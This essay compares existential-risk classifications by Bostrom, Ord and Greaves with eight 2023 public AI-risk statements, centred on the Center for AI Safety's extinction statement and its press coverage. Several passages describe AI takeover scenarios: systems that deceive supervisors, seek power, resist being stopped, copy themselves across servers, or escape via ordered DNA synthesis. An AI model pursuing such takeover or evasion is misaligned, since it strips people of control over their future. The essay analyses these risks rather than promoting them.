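# Extinction in the 2023 public statements on AI risk, and the outcomes they left out

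## Which permanent disasters are there besides extinction?

An existential risk is a threat to humanity's entire future. The term covers human extinction and also disasters that people would live through, such as a dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The concept dates from 2002, when artificial intelligence (AI) was one possible cause on a long list that included nuclear war, engineered viruses and asteroids. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a 22-word statement on AI that made headlines around the world. The only outcome of AI it mentioned was extinction.

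The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a recession in one country is local and endurable, and genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal. Bostrom defines them as risks whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", and an existential catastrophe occurs when that outcome happens.

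"Terminal" here covers more than death. Bostrom's examples for a single person are death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence. The second half of the definition applies the same idea to humanity, and the test is whether recovery remains possible. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years, however horrible, would be terminal for many of its victims but endurable for humanity as a whole, because humanity could eventually recover. A regime of the same kind that never ended would be an existential catastrophe.

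### Sorting the disasters

T. S. Eliot's lines about the world ending with a whimper inspired the names of Bostrom's four classes of 2002. The definitions of three classes refer to "posthumanity", by which he meant a possible future society of people whom technology has given much greater abilities and much longer lives.

A *bang* is a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, in which intelligent life from Earth goes extinct. In Bostrom's AI example, somebody asks a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device and kills the person who asked. In a *crunch*, human life goes on but can never develop into posthumanity. For example, a world government might use surveillance or mind control to protect itself from revolt, then stop technology from advancing.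 Bostrom compares this to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*.

A *shriek* is a posthuman future that achieves only a very narrow range of what was possible and desirable. For example, a small group might control the first superintelligence and choose its goals. If the machine is powerful enough to take over the world, everything afterwards may reflect that group's peculiar values.

The *whimper* is the slowest of the four. A posthuman civilisation arises, then gradually changes until the things people value are gone or nearly gone. Bostrom describes one route in an appendix. Machine intelligences can copy themselves almost instantly, so evolution among them could be very fast. Some agents will spend part of their resources on activities that give them no competitive advantage, as people do with play. These "hobbyists" are outcompeted by agents that spend everything on getting ahead, and the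 winners may not enjoy anything or even be conscious. If property rights hold almost perfectly, the hobbyists keep what they own, but their share of the total shrinks. If not, they may die out. Bostrom suggests taxing their competitors, which works only if a single authority at the highest level can impose the tax everywhere. The process loosely resembles what later writers call gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence to AI systems.

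Eleven years later, Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) gave the classes plainer names and defined them by technological maturity instead of posthumanity. Technological maturity is a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest that anyone could feasibly achieve. *Human extinction* now meant dying out before reaching that level. *Permanent stagnation* meant surviving without ever reaching it, because civilisation collapses and never recovers, levels off, or keeps collapsing and recovering.

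*Flawed realisation* means reaching maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", so that only a small part of the possible value comes about and nobody can feasibly put it right afterwards. Some such futures are poor from the start. Others begin well but are bound to decay, which Bostrom describes as "a flash of value, followed by perpetual dusk or darkness". *Subsequent ruination* covers a civilisation that reaches maturity with good prospects and loses them later. Bostrom included it mainly for completeness, since people today can do little about it beyond getting the start right.

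The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, reduced the scheme to three outcomes, based on what the future gets locked into. Extinction is a world without humans, unrecoverable collapse is a world without civilisation, and unrecoverable dystopia is a world with civilisation "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". According to the entry on dystopias at the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Ord further divides dystopias by who wants them: nobody, some of the people living under them, or most of those people. Bostrom had described something close to the last kind in 2013, when he imagined a reliable genie that grants humanity one wish for its future. Everyone might agree on the wish and still choose a dismally flawed world.

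| What happens | Bostrom, 2002 | Bostrom, 2013 | Ord, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent life from Earth dies out early | Bang | Human extinction | Extinction |
| Civilisation collapses for good | Crunch | Permanent stagnation | Unrecoverable collapse |
| Technology stops far below its limits | Crunch | Permanent stagnation | Unrecoverable dystopia, if little of value remains |
| Advanced technology serves poor ends for good | Shriek | Flawed realisation | Unrecoverable dystopia |
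| An advanced civilisation declines | Whimper | Flawed realisation or subsequent ruination | Depends on where the decline ends |

These classifications match only roughly. Bostrom's 2013 classification splits the "whimpers" of his 2002 one between two categories. Destructive competition among machine intelligences becomes a flawed realisation, because the fault lay in the original set-up, while conquest by hostile aliens becomes subsequent ruination. Ord sorts disasters by their final state, so his scheme has no separate class for a slow decline.

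### Why a disaster that people survive can rank beside extinction

In 2013 Bostrom called the three other classes "of comparable seriousness" to extinction. Many readers will find that surprising, because disasters in some of these classes could happen without anyone dying early.

Bostrom's reasoning starts from a comparison by the philosopher Derek Parfit between peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would also prevent the rest of human history. He believed most people would disagree. Bostrom estimates that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, it has room for about 10¹⁶ (ten thousand trillion) further lives of normal length. The deaths of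 the eight billion people now alive would then be less than a millionth of the loss. If one also counts space settlement and minds that run on computers, his estimate rises to 10⁵² lives.

Once nearly all of the loss lies in the future, survival alone saves very little of it. Let V stand for the value of a long and good future. Extinction forfeits V. A lasting dystopia that realises one hundredth of that value forfeits 0.99V, which for practical purposes is the same. If life in the dystopia is worse than no life, the loss is greater than V. (Bostrom mentions this last possibility in a footnote, under the name "hellish severity", and does not pursue it.)

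The same arithmetic can make improving the future a higher priority than ensuring survival. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* gives an example from MacAskill, another philosopher, in which humanity has an 80% chance of surviving but can expect to achieve only 10% of the possible value if it does. Guaranteeing survival would add 20 percentage points to that chance, but the future would be worth only a tenth of the best one, so the gain would be 2% of the possible value. Raising the surviving futures to their full value, with the chance of survival still at 80%, would gain 72%. The inputs are illustrative, and making the future nearly perfect may be far harder than keeping people alive. Still, most of the loss in this example occurs in futures where humanity survives.

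"Comparable seriousness" refers to the size of the loss, not its likelihood. In 2002 Bostrom thought crunches were much less probable than bangs and advised against letting them dominate anyone's thinking, but he thought shrieks had "substantial probability".

These conclusions depend on Bostrom's values. He lists his assumptions, which he says are simplified: a person's life usually has significant positive value; such values add up, so that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one; and it makes no difference when a life takes place, or whether the person already exists or will exist only because of choices people make now. The argument about stagnation also depends on an ambitious view of what humanity ought to become. Bostrom sees a plateau in technology as a catastrophe because mature technology could support vastly more and better lives, but somebody who would be content for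 people to live roughly as they do today for a million years would not. He also suggests that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology might be an existential catastrophe.

If only the people alive now count, the ranking changes a lot. Extinction then means eight billion early deaths, while a plateau that begins after their lifetimes does not harm them. A dystopia is still very bad for them if they have to live in it.

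Some moral views give less reason to think that early extinction would be enormously bad, as Hilary Greaves explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). That belief follows naturally from totalism, which judges a world by adding up the welfare of everyone who ever lives. The implications are less clear if an outcome can be bad only when it is bad for somebody. Views that put relieving suffering far ahead of adding happiness are less likely to support the belief, and some people think an early end to humanity would be a net good because of what humans do to other species. Yet Greaves expects that even people who doubt that extinction would be bad would count some other disasters as existential catastrophes, such as a permanent totalitarian takeover. These people may well consider lasting dystopia a graver danger than extinction.

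The case for ranking permanent stagnation beside extinction mostly depends on Bostrom's astronomical estimates of future lives, though the case for worrying about dystopia does not. In 2013 Bostrom also offered other grounds, such as a duty to pass on what earlier generations built, and Robert Adams's idea of the human future as a shared project to which people owe some loyalty. These are reasons to avoid any outcome that ends or cripples the project, but they don't show that permanent stagnation would be about as bad as everyone dying.

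### When everyone dies and "humanity" survives

Bostrom's 2002 paper lists a badly designed superintelligence under two classes of disaster. The disaster is a bang if the machine's goals lead it to annihilate humankind, and a shriek if it takes over and carries out faulty goals that somebody gave it by mistake. The same design error could lead to either. The class depends on what is left afterwards and on whether the machine itself counts as a form of posthumanity. Bostrom writes in a footnote that a superintelligence that holds humanity back indefinitely would be a shriek, unless the machine were too limited to count as a form of posthumanity.

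A bang requires that intelligent life from Earth go extinct. The machine that turned the solar system into a calculator came from Earth, is plainly intelligent, and is still running. If a machine can count as life, this example of a bang does not fit the definition.

Bostrom's 2013 paper defines "humanity" as all Earth-originating intelligent life, whatever its species, so an event that kills every person may not count as the extinction of humanity. Suppose an AI kills everyone and then covers the planets with factories that make paperclips, the stock example of a worthless product. The AI originated on Earth, and it could count as intelligent, because Bostrom suggests in a footnote that the word means "capable of developing language, science, technology, and cumulative culture". In another footnote he allows a civilisation of superintelligent machines to count as technologically mature.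 On this reading, "humanity" has reached maturity but produced nothing of value, which is a flawed realisation, even though humans are extinct in the everyday sense. Bostrom gives a similar example of a flawed realisation, in which machines replace biological intelligence but lack consciousness, leaving a wealthy future with, arguably, nobody in it to enjoy the wealth.

Bostrom may not have meant his definition to be that broad. In the same discussion, he considers a new intelligent species evolving on Earth after humans have died out, and he still calls humanity extinct. That is hard to reconcile with a definition that includes all intelligent life from Earth. The word "life" could also be read to exclude machines. The killing of every person would be an existential catastrophe either way, but we can say only that it might fall outside "human extinction" in his technical sense.

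Other philosophers use definitions that would count humanity's replacement by a paperclip-making AI as extinction. The best definition of existential catastrophe that Greaves finds in terms of extinction alone refers to "intelligent, sentient life", so the survival of an AI without feelings would not prevent extinction. Greaves would not call the outcome a catastrophe, however, if the unfeeling AI went on to create large numbers of beings who live well. Ord's wording has a similar effect. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a commentary on his definitions, quotes his remark that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents that people give rise to. A paperclip maker that does not respond to moral reasons would probably not qualify.

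In June 2023, Émile Torres (2023) used this ambiguity to make a political criticism of the Center for AI Safety's statement in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*. Torres, a fierce critic of the movements behind much AI safety work, distinguishes three meanings of extinction. Terminal extinction is the permanent end of *Homo sapiens*. Final extinction is that end with no successors. Normative extinction happens when there are successors but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. The paperclip AI would cause terminal and normative extinction, but not final extinction, since the AI is a successor. Torres concludes that notable signatories do not ultimately care whether *Homo sapiens* continues, so long as the right kind of beings replace it.

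The distinction is useful, and Bostrom's text supports part of the charge. He wrote in 2013 that it need not be a catastrophe if people changed so much that they became another species. But accepting such a change is very different from being indifferent to people's deaths. In 2002 Bostrom considered a view on which a good posthuman future would be a shriek if it came too late for people now alive to share in it. Torres also grants that not everyone who signed holds the worldview under attack.

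In the everyday sense, then, a warning about extinction covers more than the first class of Bostrom's 2013 scheme. It includes every future that begins with an AI killing everyone, however advanced that future is. It leaves out futures in which people survive, including versions of the scenario that Ord found the most plausible existential risk from AI, in which an AI system seizes control. *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, a post that reproduces thirteen pages of his book, contains his account of this scenario, which he writes "needn't involve the extinction of humanity". People would have permanently given up control of their future, and what followed would depend on how a small number of them had set up the system. The result might be decent, with luck, or it might be a dystopia with no way out. Ord also mentions a "slow slide" in which people hand an ever larger share of power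 to AI systems.

### An older habit

The tendency to talk only about extinction began well before 2023. In 2013 Bostrom complained that writers on existential risk had mostly dealt with human extinction alone and left out his three other classes.

Bostrom's own papers also emphasize extinction. In 2002 he listed eleven kinds of "bang", or sudden extinction, and five crunches, four shrieks and three whimpers, counting the "something unforeseen" entry in each. In 2013 he reported that people who have examined the question typically put total existential risk this century at 10–20%, but both figures in his footnote to that sentence cover only extinction. One is the median answer in an informal poll of experts, a 19% chance that the human species dies out before 2100. The other comes from the British government's Stern Review of climate economics, which assumed a 0.1% chance a year, or 9.5% over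 a century. Some of this imbalance is reasonable, since Bostrom thought bangs were the easiest class to understand and crunches were improbable. It is harder to defend in an estimate of total risk, which should also include other permanent disasters.

He had also suggested in 2002 why some dangers get more attention than others. If people's sense of what is realistic comes partly from films, television and novels, they will overestimate the likelihood of scenarios that make a good story. He called this the good-story bias, and proposed correcting for it by giving more credence to dull hypotheses and less to dramatic ones.

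Bostrom's example of a boring, neglected scenario was extinction itself, in which humankind is suddenly gone, without warning and with nobody to take its place. He contrasted this with a more exciting story in which human heroes beat back monsters or robot warriors. He thought it extremely unlikely that people would die in a conventional war with robots of roughly human intelligence, a picture he described as common in the mass media. He was therefore not predicting that extinction would crowd out stagnation and slow decline. The bias toward exciting stories can still help to explain why a plateau or a gradual erosion of values gets little notice, since neither has much of a plot, but it does not show that sudden extinction was ever the most popular scenario.

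*Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (Nautilus, 2020) is a shortened version of the account of AI in Ord's book. It keeps his references to *Brave New World* and the story *With Folded Hands* as pictures of what a misaligned AI might produce, but omits the slow slide and the passage explaining that a takeover need not mean extinction. The word "extinction" occurs once, as the example of an "extremely bad" result in a survey of AI researchers. The article would not have taught readers the difference between takeover and extinction, though the cuts are weak evidence of a preference for emphasizing extinction, since an editor short of space would have had to cut something.

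Some scholars also set aside permanent disasters other than extinction. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review article, repeats Bostrom's broad definition of existential risk, mentions "some more esoteric dystopian scenarios", and then treats the term as interchangeable with extinction risk for the purposes of the review. That is reasonable in an article about extinction, but readers who first meet the term there may think the two mean the same thing.

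## What did the public statements of 2023 say?

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Over the next eight months, researchers, company heads and governments published at least eight prominent warnings about where such systems might lead. They described different worst outcomes. Some warned that people could lose control of their civilisation and others that everyone could die, while the governments warned of "catastrophic" harm without defining it.

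### Two warnings in March

The earliest of the eight statements was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. The institute dated the letter 22 March and published it on 29 March.

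The signatories described the danger in four questions. They asked whether we should let machines fill our information channels with propaganda and untruth, and whether we should automate every job, including the fulfilling ones. Both questions extend things AI was already starting to do. Looking further ahead, they asked whether we should build nonhuman minds that might "eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether we should risk "loss of control of our civilization".

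The outcomes described in these last two questions could be very bad even if nobody died. If machines do all the important work and make all the important decisions, people have lost control of their civilisation, even if they live long and comfortable lives. If they can never regain control, the result is gradual disempowerment. The letter does not specify whether "replace us" means replacing people in offices and parliaments or, worse, replacing them on Earth altogether. Its main text does not contain the words "extinction" or "existential", although its notes cite Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a paper on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk.

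The signatories also objected to "unelected tech leaders" making these decisions. They asked for well-funded institutions to cope with the economic and political disruption that AI would cause, "especially to democracy".

Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, then the head of the image-generation company Stability AI. By 5 May the institute had 27,565 signatures. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, also signed. The institute's list of its most prominent signatories includes three researchers from DeepMind but no head of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies.

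We can't tell from a signature which of the four questions worried the signatory. In an FAQ published two days after the letter's release, the Future of Life Institute (2023) acknowledged that not every signatory agreed with it completely, and that people had maliciously added false names to the list after the letter leaked early on social media.

On the day the letter was released, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI for some twenty years, replied in TIME. He had not signed it because he thought it was "understating the seriousness of the situation" and asking for too little.

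Yudkowsky's article is about a single outcome, the death of all humans and all other biological life. He wrote that if anybody builds a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He expected that such an AI would neither do what people want nor care about them or any other sentient beings. It would not need to hate people to kill them, because it could use their atoms for something else. He wrote that it would think millions of times faster than humans and could escape from the internet into the physical world, for example by emailing DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order. Humanity would not get a second try, because a failed first attempt would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

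In Yudkowsky's account, people lose control and then die. He does not discuss a world in which they lose control and live. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces, and for countries to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He thought policymakers would agree to measures on that scale only if they realised that their own children would otherwise die.

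### OpenAI's undefined "existential risk"

On 22 May 2023, three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman (its chief executive), Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published *Governance of superintelligence*. They proposed that the leading developers coordinate and that an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, inspect the most powerful AI projects. They also called for research on how to make a superintelligence safe. "Given the possibility of existential risk", they argued, the world could not just react to problems as they arose. The authority would concentrate on existential risk and leave other matters, such as what an AI is allowed to say, to individual countries.

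Altman and his colleagues did not explain what they meant by "existential risk". Readers who knew Bostrom's work could take the phrase to include lasting dystopia and permanent stagnation, but others would probably take it to mean that everyone might die. AI Business wrote in the summary at the top of *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power* that superintelligence "might wipe out humanity", which Altman and his colleagues had not written.

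The three founders came close to describing one of Bostrom's "crunches", the world government that halts technology. They wrote that stopping the development of superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work. They mentioned surveillance as a drawback of stopping AI, but did not discuss whether AI itself might make such a regime possible.

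### Twenty-two words

Altman and Sutskever both signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which came out eight days later, on 30 May. In 22 words, the signatories declare that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" ought to be a global priority "alongside" other dangers to whole societies, and they give pandemics and nuclear war as examples.

The signatories did not give a probability or a date, and they did not explain how AI would cause extinction. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that they also didn't propose a way to reduce the risk or say who should be responsible for doing so. This made the statement easy to sign, because someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who put it at 90% could both agree with it.

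More than 350 people had signed by the day of release. The first two names were Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies were missing from the pause letter's list of prominent names, all signed this time. So did the climate writer Bill McKibben, the cryptographer Martin Hellman, the former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid and the singer Grimes. Meta's leaders did not sign, and neither did LeCun, who worked there. The Center for AI Safety confirmed signatures by email or personal contact.

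Bengio, Russell, Mostaque and Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed both texts. The letter they signed in March included questions about becoming obsolete and losing control of civilisation, but the sentence they signed two months later mentions neither. The sentence is clearer than the letter, because the letter's "replace us" can mean several things, while most people take "extinction" to mean that everybody dies. But someone who read only the sentence would not learn that its signatories might also fear a future in which people survive.

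Later writers have treated the two texts as expressing the same worry. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) quotes them one after the other as examples of concern about existential risk. From the letter it quotes only the questions about replacement and loss of control, leaving out those about propaganda and jobs. The term "existential risk" fairly describes what the texts have in common if it has Bostrom's broad meaning. If it means only extinction, it turns the letter's question about losing control into one about extinction, which the signatories did not ask.

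### What surrounded the statement

A 78-word preamble preceded the 22-word statement on the Center's web page. In it, the Center wrote that experts, journalists, policymakers and the public were discussing "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI", but that people could find it difficult to voice concerns about "some of advanced AI's most severe risks". It wanted a short statement to overcome this obstacle. The preamble refers to several severe risks, but the statement names only one risk from AI, extinction.

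The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) has the headline "Top AI Scientists Warn: Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". Further down, the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, mentions "immediate AI risks like malicious use, misinformation, and disempowerment" and urges industry and governments to also confront the risk that future AI systems could threaten human existence.

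Disempowerment therefore appeared in the material journalists received on the day, but Hendrycks put it alongside misinformation, among the problems people were already dealing with. Journalists could not have learned from this that a permanent loss of human influence might be about as bad as extinction, or that the same future systems could cause it.

About a week later, staff at the Center for AI Safety wrote in *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, under the heading "Top Scientists Warn of Extinction Risks from AI", that AI also posed other risks, "including misinformation, arbitrary bias, cyberattacks, and weaponization". These are mostly present harms and forms of misuse. They would matter to someone who thought the Center was ignoring the problems of 2023, but none of them is a permanent disaster in itself. In a separate item about competition between AI developers, the staff argued that natural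 selection will tend to favour AI systems that disempower human beings, but they did not connect this to the statement.

The Center's website gave a much fuller picture. At the time it had a list of eight kinds of risk:

- *Weaponisation*: people use AI for destructive purposes, such as designing chemical weapons.
- *Misinformation*: a flood of AI-generated falsehoods and persuasion makes it harder for society to deal with its problems.
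- *Proxy gaming*: an AI with a flawed objective finds ways to achieve it at the expense of what people value.
- *Enfeeblement*: people hand over so many important tasks to machines that they become dependent on them and lose the ability to govern themselves.
- *Value lock-in*: AI gives so much power to a small group that it can entrench an oppressive system.
- *Emergent goals*: AI systems develop aims that nobody intended.
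- *Deception*: AI systems mislead the people who are supposed to supervise them.
- *Power-seeking*: AI systems try to gain power, which can make them hard to control.

Enfeeblement is close to gradual disempowerment, and the Center compared it to the film *WALL-E*, in which pampered humans depend on machines for everything. Value lock-in is close to lasting dystopia. Proxy gaming and the last three items are ways an AI might go wrong, and any of them could lead to extinction or to a takeover that people survive. DigitalRosh's *8 Examples of AI Risk*, which paraphrases the list, introduces it by claiming that such systems could "pose existential risks to humanity".

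The Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement, had already described two of the outcomes that the statement left out. It kept both when it later replaced its eight kinds of risk with four: malicious use, an AI race, organisational accidents and rogue AIs. Under malicious use, it warns that governments could use AI for surveillance and to suppress dissent, and that AI might "perpetuate any ongoing moral catastrophes". Enfeeblement now appears under the AI race, as a result of companies automating more and more of the economy.

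### The headlines

News organisations reported the statement on 30 May and the following day. The headlines of nine stories were very similar:

- the New York Times published Roose's *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023);
- the BBC's story was *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn*;
- the Associated Press distributed *Artificial Intelligence Raises Risk Of Extinction, Experts Say In New Warning*;
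- public radio listeners in Minnesota could read MPR News' *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* (2023);
- Fortune had Bove's *Sam Altman and other technologists warn* (2023), where the headline goes on to "a 'risk of extinction'";
- ABC News had Zahn's *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'* (2023);
- CNN had Darcy's *Experts are warning AI could lead to human extinction* (2023);
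- Fox News had Cohen's *Experts warn artificial intelligence could lead to 'extinction'* (2023);
- the German broadcaster DW quoted "risk of extinction" in its headline too.

None of the nine headlines mentions disempowerment, oppression or any other permanent outcome. Some headlines elsewhere did not use the word "extinction", such as that of Goudarzi (2023) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Nine headlines are too few to represent the whole press, though they come from some of the largest news organisations in the English-speaking world.

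The headline writers can't fairly be blamed for focusing on extinction, since it was the only outcome in the sentence they were summarising and the Center's press release had used the word in its own headline. But some of them changed the comparison with other dangers. The signatories had written that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority *alongside* pandemics and nuclear war, which doesn't mean that the dangers are equally large. Fortune's headline described the risk as "on par with" pandemics and nuclear warfare, and ABC's described it as "like" them. The Center's headline had already made a similar change, with "on Scale with Nuclear War".

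Some of the articles were broader than their headlines. MPR News opened with the possibility that AI models might "take control over humans or destroy the world". The BBC's headline was about extinction, but its article listed four disaster scenarios from the Center's website, which OODA Loop's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* reproduces. These included two serious outcomes besides extinction. One was enfeeblement, with the comparison to *WALL-E*. The other was that AI could concentrate power and allow regimes to "enforce narrow values through pervasive surveillance and oppressive censorship".

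### From July to November

OpenAI's next major warning was broader than the statement its leaders had just signed. On 5 July, Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the company's work on alignment (making AI systems follow human intentions), wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that superintelligence "could lead to the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". They announced a new research team that aimed to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligence within four years. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. Sutskever and Leike also listed present risks that other OpenAI staff were working on, such as disinformation, discrimination and overreliance on AI.

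The words "or even" make extinction the more extreme of two possibilities, but Sutskever and Leike considered disempowerment serious enough to mention first. Business Insider narrowed this to extinction in its headline, although the article quoted both outcomes.

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), published in October, gave the most detailed account of possible outcomes among the eight texts. Its 24 authors included Russell, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They warned that AI could worsen social injustice, weaken people's shared understanding of reality and help criminals and terrorists. They added that AI in the hands of a few powerful actors could "cement or exacerbate global inequities" and enable automated warfare, mass manipulation and pervasive surveillance.

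The paper describes two ways in which people might lose control. In one, AI systems pursue goals that nobody wanted and resist attempts to stop them. They might win people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers and copy themselves across the world's servers. In the other, people freely give the systems influence. Once AI is faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and armies that insist on careful human checking may fall behind those that do not. AI systems would then take over more and more important roles. Either way, the authors feared an irreversible loss of control that might end in enormous loss of life and in "the marginalization or even extinction of humanity".

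Marginalisation here means nearly what the pause letter meant by people becoming obsolete. Bengio and colleagues also insisted that society address both present and future harms, and asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

Miotti and Wasil (2023) took the opposite approach later that month in *Taking control*. Both worked for Control AI, a campaign group, and they wrote for the governments about to meet at the AI Safety Summit in Britain. They proposed a worldwide cap on the computing power used to train an AI, and a single multinational laboratory that alone could exceed it. Companies working below the cap on systems that might still be dangerous would first have to prove them safe. "Extinction" appears in the title and in the first sentence of the summary, and the paper presents nearly all its proposals as ways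 to reduce extinction risk.

Some of Miotti and Wasil's evidence is about something broader than extinction. They accurately quote the 22-word statement as an acknowledgement of extinction risk by leading researchers and company heads. In the same paragraph, however, they cite Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance of a "civilization-scale catastrophe", which need not kill everyone. They also quote Ian Hogarth, head of the British government's AI taskforce, who had written that "God-like" AI could bring about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". Obsolescence is a separate outcome that people could survive, but Miotti and Wasil do not discuss it.

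They also said they would consider the summit's result "adequate" only if every participant acknowledged that continuing to develop the most advanced AI poses an extinction risk to humanity. The governments did not acknowledge this. James and Suleiman (2023) reported in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* that the participants, including the United States and China, agreed on a declaration, which Britain published on 1 November, the summit's first day. The strongest warning in the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and the text does not contain the words "extinction" or "existential".

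The declaration covers many present concerns, including bias, privacy and deceptive content. For the most advanced systems, it adds misuse, particularly in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The governments did not say whether a loss of control might be permanent or what life would be like after it. What they meant by a catastrophe could include a very destructive cyberattack from which everyone eventually recovers.

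### The eight texts compared

The table shows which outcomes each text mentions as possible results of AI. It counts loss of control only if people might survive it, since some of the texts mention it just as a step towards extinction.

| Text | Extinction | Lasting loss of control or influence | Lasting dystopia | Permanent stagnation or collapse | Present harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, Future of Life Institute, March | Unclear ("replace us") | Yes | No | No | Yes |
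| Yudkowsky in TIME, March | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI, May | Unclear ("existential risk") | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | In general terms |
| Extinction statement, Center for AI Safety, May | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI, July | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| *Managing AI Risks*, Bengio and colleagues, October | Yes | Yes | In part: surveillance and entrenched inequality | No | Yes |
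| *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil, October | Yes | Only in a quotation from Hogarth | No | No | No |
| Bletchley Declaration, UK Government, November | No | Control problems, perhaps temporary | No | No | Yes |

Public warnings did not become steadily narrower during 2023. Two months before the Center's statement, Yudkowsky wrote only about extinction, and two of the three texts that clearly warn of a lasting loss of control or influence came after the statement. The pause letter and the extinction statement differ most, but even that difference does not show that anyone's concerns had changed. Bengio, Russell and Gillian Hadfield, a law professor at the University of Toronto, signed both and also co-wrote the October paper. Sutskever wrote of "existential risk" on 22 May, signed a warning about extinction on 30 May, and wrote of disempowerment "or even" extinction on 5 July. They are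 much more likely to have accepted different wordings for different purposes than to have changed their minds twice.

Much of the narrowing to extinction therefore happened in the one-sentence statement and the headlines about it. The Center's staff had described enfeeblement and oppressive regimes on their own website, but they named only extinction in the statement, and the headlines repeated it.

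That explains why disempowerment was missing in May, but not why the other permanent disasters were. None of the eight texts explicitly mentions permanent stagnation or unrecoverable collapse, and only Bengio and colleagues come close to describing a lasting dystopia. If the Center had taken its list of outcomes from the other seven texts, the statement would have included disempowerment and perhaps surveillance, but it would still have left out most of Bostrom's categories.

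## Why did the organisers choose one sentence about extinction?

Staff at the Center for AI Safety had already written about enfeeblement and entrenched oppression, so they knew of these outcomes when they left them out of the statement. The organisers have explained why they wanted a public statement and why they kept it short. But neither the launch documents nor later testimony from the man who says he started the statement gives a reason for writing "extinction" rather than "existential" or "catastrophic". We can only infer the reasons, and some of the obvious ones are weak.

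### What the organisers said

David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Canada's parliament that he "initiated" the statement in 2023. He had learned about deep learning from Geoffrey Hinton's online lectures in 2012, concluded that it might produce superintelligence within a few decades, and gone to Montreal to study under Yoshua Bengio. He hoped the experts would have good reasons not to worry about human extinction, but found that "nobody was really thinking about it". He said the subject was taboo for most of his time in the field, and researchers feared that discussing it would harm their careers. Hinton and Bengio later became the statement's first two signatories.

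Krueger (2023) had described the same attitude in *Facing AI extinction*, published in New Scientist in April, about a month before the statement came out. Krueger wrote that AI had been through several rounds of hype that came to nothing. By 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence, and were working on narrower problems such as self-driving cars. When people outside the field raised the question again, researchers dismissed them as ignorant and their worries as science fiction.

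Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, spoke for the statement when it came out. A week later the Center told its newsletter readers that it had written the text. That is compatible with Krueger's account, since he could have proposed a statement that the Center's staff then drafted, but it doesn't show who chose the word "extinction". According to Roose, who interviewed Hendrycks, the organisers first showed the text to a few prominent experts. One was Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely about AI's dangers. The text then reached several big AI companies, where some employees signed it.

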